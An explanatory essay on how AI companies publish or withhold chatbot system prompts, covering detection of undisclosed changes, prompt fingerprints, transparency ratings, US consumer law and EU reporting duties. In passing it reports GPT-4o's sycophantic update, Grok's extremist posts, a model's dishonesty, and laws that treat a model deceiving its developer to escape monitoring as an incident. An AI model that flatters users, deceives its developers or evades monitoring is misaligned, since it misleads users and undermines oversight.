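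Short test prompts do not trigger some changes. From September 2025, ChatGPT sent some emotional messages to a different model. To detect this, a tester would have to repeatedly send the kind of message a distressed person writes, rather than the letter "x" or a request for a random colour.

A fault that affects few requests is also easy to miss. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated what share of requests a reseller was secretly sending to another model. When the true share was half, their estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by less than 2 points with 2,500. Even the smaller error is too large to reveal a fault like the one in Claude's servers, which affected fewer than 1% of requests for most of August 2025. That fault also tended to affect the same users repeatedly, so a tester with one account might have seen either no faulty answers or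 many.

Personalisation also makes changes harder to detect, because two people can get different answers from the same version of a chatbot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tests this on six assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Scripted users who differ only in their politics first reveal their views through small talk. Each then asks a political question and presses twice for a direct answer. The topics range from abortion and Catalan independence to pineapple on pizza, a harmless comparison. The assistants' behaviour varied widely on contested issues. Grok also adapted to users on subjects they had not mentioned, such as gun control. The study found that this behaviour changes between versions, so a tester with a blank account could miss a change that affects people who have revealed their politics. Memory of earlier chats probably has similar effects.

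Outsiders also lose access to old versions. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, anyone who wanted to compare it with the version that replaced it needed answers saved beforehand. An archive of prompts doesn't solve this, because running an old prompt on a new model doesn't show what users saw at the time.

Companies can make testing harder, deliberately or not. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise their test requests and keep answering those consistently while changing its other answers. They have no evidence that any provider did so. On 24 September 2025, however, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the researchers' one-token test there. Such tests still worked on OpenAI's own API, so the company was probably not trying to stop them.

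### How to make publication checkable

The simplest improvement is the automatic publishing that Willison suggested to xAI. The program that installs a prompt would also publish it, and would not install a prompt it couldn't publish. Nobody could then forget to update the archive, but the program would reveal a fault like xAI's only if it published the fully assembled instructions.

A company could help outsiders detect undisclosed changes to its system prompt by attaching a fingerprint of the prompt to every reply. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one comma produces a different code. Anyone could compute the fingerprint of the published prompt and compare it with the one on a reply. If the company also signed each fingerprint digitally, a user could later prove which one had come with a bad answer. The date and a user's saved memories vary from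 chat to chat, so the company would have to leave them out of the fingerprint or fingerprint them separately.

Fingerprints would also be useful for text that a company wants to keep secret. Anthropic could publish one for each of the six reminders it may send Claude during a chat. Outsiders couldn't read the reminders, but they would know the day one changed and could compare Claude's answers before and after. If Anthropic later released the wording, outsiders could confirm it was the text in use at the time. xAI could have done the same with the old instructions it blamed in July 2025.

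A signed fingerprint proves only what the company claims to have used. A dishonest company could sign one prompt and give the model another. Mathematical proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes per proof even for a fairly small model. A faster method still needs the provider's cooperation. For now, an inspector with access to the company's servers would be more practical.

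Companies could also use notices in the product to tell users about changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey that showed participants examples from the published Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 prompts, includes mock-ups of such notices. One is a pop-up that appears when the company introduces a new model or updates the chatbot's personality. This would be easy to build, and people could start comparing answers that day. Another highlights the lines of the prompt that caused an unwanted answer. This would be much harder to do reliably, because the company would have to find the cause by removing lines and repeating the question, and the cause may not be in the prompt.

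Companies could help outsiders measure regressions most by keeping old versions available, with their prompts and settings. Researchers could then put new questions to the old and new versions instead of relying on answers somebody happened to save. Keeping old models running costs money, and a company has good reason not to offer the public a model it withdrew as harmful, but it could limit access to approved researchers and keep each version for, say, a year. Using both versions, researchers could detect a rise in bad answers from 2% to 6% with fewer than 750 questions.

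## What do companies gain by publishing, and who can hold them to it?

A chatbot's maker could publish its prompts automatically, or attach a fingerprint to every reply, at little cost. Whether it does depends on what it gains from openness and whether anyone can hold it to a promise after the public loses interest.

### The case that publication is mostly for show

When Anthropic began publishing Claude's prompts in August 2024, some people in the industry saw it as a move against competitors. In ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, Alastair Paterson, who runs the data protection firm Harmonic Security, said he thought Anthropic wanted to look more open than OpenAI and Google, and had probably decided that the publicity was worth any extra risk. Nick Dobos, a prominent builder of custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform, praised the decision on X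 and contrasted it with OpenAI's secrecy. Neither man claimed inside knowledge, and publishing the prompts could be useful even if Anthropic did it to improve its image.

Publishing a prompt takes little work, because the text already exists, and gives up little secrecy, because outsiders can often extract it anyway. Shaked Reiner, a researcher at the security firm CyberArk Labs, told ITPro that attackers would "inevitably get their hands on system prompts", so publication mainly helps ordinary users. This is a good argument for publishing, but it also means that a company gets credit for releasing a document it could hardly have kept secret, while withholding its training examples and reward signals.

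The timing of two of the promises is also suspicious. Unlike Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI made theirs within days of a scandal, when they most needed good publicity. All three companies chose what to disclose, and Grok's extremist posts and Claude's server faults both came at least partly from layers that xAI and Anthropic had never offered to disclose. No company named a penalty for breaking its promise.

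ITPro's headline suggested that Anthropic might force OpenAI to publish its prompts too. Nearly two years later, however, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that seven of the nine companies it rated disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their deployed models, with Anthropic and xAI the exceptions. If publishing prompts were such an easy way to gain a reputation, more companies should have copied Anthropic. So either the gain in reputation is small, or publishing has more drawbacks than it seems to.

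### Reasons for secrecy

The usual argument for keeping prompts secret is that attackers who know the rules may find them easier to get around. The specialists ITPro interviewed found this argument weak. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro said that a prompt could help with some attacks, but that many others don't depend on it and often begin by getting the model to ignore its prompt. Peter van der Putten, who directs an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, warned against exaggerating either the risks of publication or the importance of the prompt. Anthropic still publishes its prompts, so it evidently finds the risk acceptable.

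A company may also want to protect its work, because a good prompt can take months of testing and a rival can copy it in seconds. Levin and colleagues designed their statistical test for companies that suspect someone has copied their prompt.

Companies are less likely to mention that publishing a prompt can embarrass them. Once xAI had published its instruction to "assume good intent", critics could quote it while governments investigated Grok's sexualised images. A published line can also attract more blame than it deserves, as xAI's line about politically incorrect claims probably did in July 2025. OpenAI has never had to defend a line of ChatGPT's official prompt in this way because it hasn't published that prompt, but it did have to explain why the public prompt for Codex mentioned goblins.

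### The case that publication changes conduct

The same embarrassment is the best reason to expect publication to do some good. An employee who wants to add an instruction protecting the company's owner must expect a journalist to read it within a day or two. When readers objected to the hidden safeguard described in the Fable 5 system card, they could quote Anthropic's own words, and Anthropic backed down in two days.

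However, publication only deters a company from doing what it would be ashamed of. Two months after promising openness, xAI used a public file to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, because its owner wanted people to know that Grok had changed. A company also doesn't have to explain a reversal when readers notice it. Anthropic's archive made it easy to see that the company had deleted Fable's rule against encouraging people to keep talking, but Anthropic gave no reason there.

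The best evidence that publication restrains companies would be the edits that staff decided against because the public would see them. Outsiders can't count those edits, so they may underestimate how much publication achieves.

*Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of other kinds of disclosure by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, argues that disclosure changes a company's conduct when people use the information in everyday decisions and the company notices and responds. One of its successful examples is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. Diners see the grade on the way in, and restaurants with bad grades lose customers.

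Few people read a system prompt of several thousand words before choosing a chatbot, and those who do would struggle to tell a good prompt from a bad one. The readers who matter are a few specialists and journalists, so companies feel more pressure from the press than from lost customers. This pressure is strong during a scandal and weak at other times, which may be why xAI could stop updating its prompt repository without much trouble.

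*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to hold its makers accountable. People may see a system without understanding it, or understand it and have no power to change it. Both problems arose with Grok. Readers of the July 2025 prompt saw a real instruction and probably took it for the main cause of the extremist posts. In January 2026, readers understood the rule about good intent well enough, but only xAI could change it.

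### What the raters reward

Transparency ratings could supply some of the missing pressure by turning long documents into grades that investors, employees and journalists will notice. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies were taking the institute's ratings more seriously and that four of the five American companies had answered its questionnaire, though he has an interest in saying so. In the next edition the number was still four, because Meta answered but xAI, for the first time, did not.

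The institute has assessed system prompts in at least three editions, published in July 2025, December 2025 (with evidence gathered up to November) and July 2026. Its demanding 2026 definition of full transparency requires a company to release the exact prompts it uses in deployed systems, keep their version histories and explain its main design decisions. Anthropic falls short of this standard because it publishes one of several versions and seldom gives reasons. The institute's entry does mention that the published prompts omit tool descriptions and don't cover the API. Elsewhere it calls Anthropic's transparency about its prompts and behavioural rules "industry-leading", which is true, but largely because other companies disclose so little.

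The entry on xAI shows how little the institute checks. It says that xAI "regularly releases" the full text of its prompts and, a few lines later, that the repository was last updated in December 2025. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so by then xAI hadn't updated the repository for about half a year. The entry also names Grok 4.1 as the model under review, but lists prompts only for Grok 4, Grok 3 and some features on X. Like the earlier editions, it doesn't mention the unpublished instructions that xAI blamed for the July 2025 posts.

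The Future of Life Institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It could do more to check prompts, though, by comparing the published text with extracted copies, or at least lowering a company's rating when the latest prompt is several months old.

The institute counts the published versions of each Claude prompt, which provides a small check on whether entries disappear from the archive. No model's count fell between July 2025 and July 2026. The institute counted three versions for Haiku 4.5 in 2026, so the November 2025 entry that Willison later didn't mention was probably still in the archive when the institute looked. Outsiders could check this more easily if the institute saved a copy of the archive with each edition.

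Publishing prompts seems to do little for a company's grade, so a company that wants a better one has no strong reason to start there. Seven reviewers grade companies on broad domains, and prompts are one of ten indicators in the domain on information sharing, with no fixed weight. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B- in that domain without publishing any prompts. xAI, which does publish its prompts, received a D, the same grade as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which don't. xAI's grade may be fair, because it disclosed little else.

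Companies also lose little in the ratings when they break promises. In the same edition, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with a durable one. Pledges to pause matter much more than pledges about prompts, so a lapse in publishing prompts is unlikely to hurt a company's rating more.

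A second rating gives better evidence that companies respond to being measured. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani et al. (2025) asked developers for information while scoring them, and each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Companies evidently had a good deal of information that they were willing to release but hadn't released until someone asked for it and planned to publish the answer.

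Scores then fell overall in the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but that edition was also a harder test. The researchers had raised the standard for several of the 100 indicators, according to the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it cares about transparency, rather than on incentives across the industry. This would explain why Anthropic's example has had so little effect on its competitors.

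This index, too, relies heavily on what companies report about themselves, at least in its 2024 edition. Counting documents is still useful when nearly all companies have published none. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), only four of which had their own system card. But once a company has published a document, raters also need to know whether it is complete and current, which they can't learn by checking that it exists.

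### Can a broken promise be illegal?

In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may break consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, whether or not the company meant to. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies, and states have similar laws. A first case typically ends with an order to stop, and the company risks heavy fines only if it then breaks the order.

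The same reasoning could apply to promises about chatbots, though each of the three companies would have a defence. xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts is specific, and xAI has said that the instructions behind the July 2025 posts were missing from its repository. But the FTC would have to show that the promise affected people's choices, and probably few people use Grok because its prompts are published. Testimony from developers who chose to build on Grok because they could read its prompts would be better evidence of that effect.

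Anthropic's case concerns how it described its prompt archive more than anything it promised. It called the archive the latest default prompts, which could have misled readers if it was already using several versions of its core prompt. Anthropic later corrected that impression itself.

OpenAI could fall back on the weaker version of its promise, which was only to "try" to announce changes. A subscriber who paid for longer thinking in January 2026 and got less would have a stronger complaint about the product than about the missing announcement.

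This kind of law has the side effect of discouraging precise promises about prompts, because they give regulators something to test and a company that promises nothing can't break its word. A careful lawyer will therefore prefer "try to communicate" to "communicate", or advise the company to make no promise.

Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief on the flattering version of GPT-4o comes close to outlining an investigation. A former FTC chief technologist co-wrote it, and it names enforcers among its intended readers. The brief compares OpenAI's public commitment to "rigorous measurement" of safety with the company's later admission that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. A deception case requires this kind of gap between a company's claims and its actions.

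The brief also asks what OpenAI's internal messages show about its knowledge of the risk, who authorised the update, and how OpenAI told affected users that the model had been validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. The last question goes beyond anything OpenAI promised. A post on a company's website may never reach someone who stopped taking their medication after ChatGPT praised the idea, and that person needs it more than the people who follow release notes.

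The brief mentions no enforcement action over OpenAI's promises up to that point. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the public might not know if it had opened one.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the developers of the most capable models, regardless of what they promise users. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil those duties. Under Measure 7.1 of the code, a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must include the system prompt and set out the principles the model is meant to follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse.

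Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on prompts. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's.

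The code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that a company must provide the prompts for all of its own products that use the model. Chan's main reason is that the AI Office can't judge a company's safeguards from one prompt if the others differ. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions, while its API prompt did not. Chan doesn't think the rule covers prompts written by other companies that build on the model, since the developer can't know these in advance.

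On Chan's reading, Anthropic would have to give the AI Office every version of Claude's core prompt, along with the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork. Chan's brief is not legal advice or an official interpretation, so a company might submit less.

The code defines a system prompt as the instructions and context a model receives "before a user interaction begins". That seems to include tool descriptions, which Anthropic leaves out of its archive, but not the reminders Anthropic may add during a chat. Companies must also keep a detailed description of how their software components feed into one another and provide it on request, which gives the AI Office another way to get some of this material. An official who had asked xAI for this description in June 2025 might have learned about the software code that later added old instructions to Grok's prompt.

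Chan also argues that a submitted prompt must match the one in use, since the definition concerns what the model receives. He suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether their prompts are current, compare the prompts with extracted copies, and request documents on how companies prevent unauthorised changes. These modest checks go further than the ratings.

### When a company has to report a change

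A company must update its report when it has reason to believe that a change has seriously undermined its case for accepting the model's *systemic risks*. These are risks of large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The code's examples of possible triggers include further post-training and new tools. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the new version. The update must include a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed.

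The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering came before the code, but it shows how this might work. The update was further post-training, and the code mentions public mental health among the things a systemic risk can threaten. OpenAI estimated at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small effect on each could add up. But the company itself judges, at least at first, whether a change has undermined its case. OpenAI thought the update was harmless, so it would probably have seen no reason to report it.

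Many ordinary regressions fall outside the rule. The code lists an increase in the computing a model uses to answer as a reason for an update, because a model that thinks longer may become more dangerous. OpenAI instead cut GPT-5.2's thinking time, which may have given users worse answers but hardly created a systemic risk.

A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. Prompts can change much more often. xAI rewrote Grok's several times in one week of July 2025, so the AI Office could have a current report and still not know which prompt Grok was using.

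The public sees much less, because companies have to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI and Google can therefore comply with the code without showing users any part of their prompts. To check whether a company has submitted its prompts, outsiders have to ask the AI Office or the company.

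The table compares Anthropic's archive, the most complete public one, with the report under the code.

| | Anthropic's public archive | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | One version of the core prompt in the Claude apps | All prompts in the company's own products, if Chan is right |
| Timing | When Anthropic chooses | By launch, after changes that undermine the safety case, and usually every six months for top models |
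| Reasons for changes | Seldom | Required in the changelog |
| Readers | Anyone | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
| Ways to check it | Extracted copies and behavioural tests | The same, plus questions and documents from the company |
| Result of a serious error | Bad publicity | Possible demands for information, access to the model or a recall |

The powers in the last row are new. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Most of the incidents described here happened before that date.

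### Laws about incidents

American state laws on advanced AI require companies to report certain incidents, but not the kind most chatbot users would recognise. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act gives it 72 hours. Both laws require a developer to alert an authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

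The two laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events. The first three are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Flattery, extremist posts and faulty servers fit none of these definitions. The dishonesty of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to the fourth, but that definition excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI reported no increased risk of catastrophe.

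These laws matter because a company may have no reporting rule of its own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Anthropic had published procedures for meeting its deadlines in California and Europe.

China's rules cover more of what chatbots say. Providers there must remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the content to the authorities. They might well have had to report posts like Grok's of July 2025. But Chinese law also treats much political criticism as unlawful, so these duties also help the government control what people can read.

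### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

A regulator can see material that a company has good reason to keep from the public, such as the exact conditions that trigger a warning about cyberattacks. It can also demand the reason for a change and the supporting documents, whereas Willison could only guess why Anthropic had added its copyright rules to Fable 5.1's prompt.

But a regulator has limited staff and doesn't know how each user's chatbot behaved last week. Users noticed most of the incidents described here before any official document helped them, and some of the most useful analysis came from unpaid enthusiasts. If the AI Office alone had a copy of Claude's prompts, the parent who got an axolotl instead of a hedgehog would have no way to find out why. Outsiders also wouldn't know if the office had ignored a warning.

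In a 2024 open letter quoted by ITPro, current and former AI company employees complained that companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Europe has since strengthened companies' obligations to share information with governments much more than with civil society.

Publishing prompts and disclosing them to the AI Office would work better together. A company could publish its prompts, and the AI Office could use its own copies to confirm that the public text is complete and current, without revealing anything the company is entitled to keep secret. This would add little work for OpenAI and Google, which have already agreed to give the AI Office their prompts.
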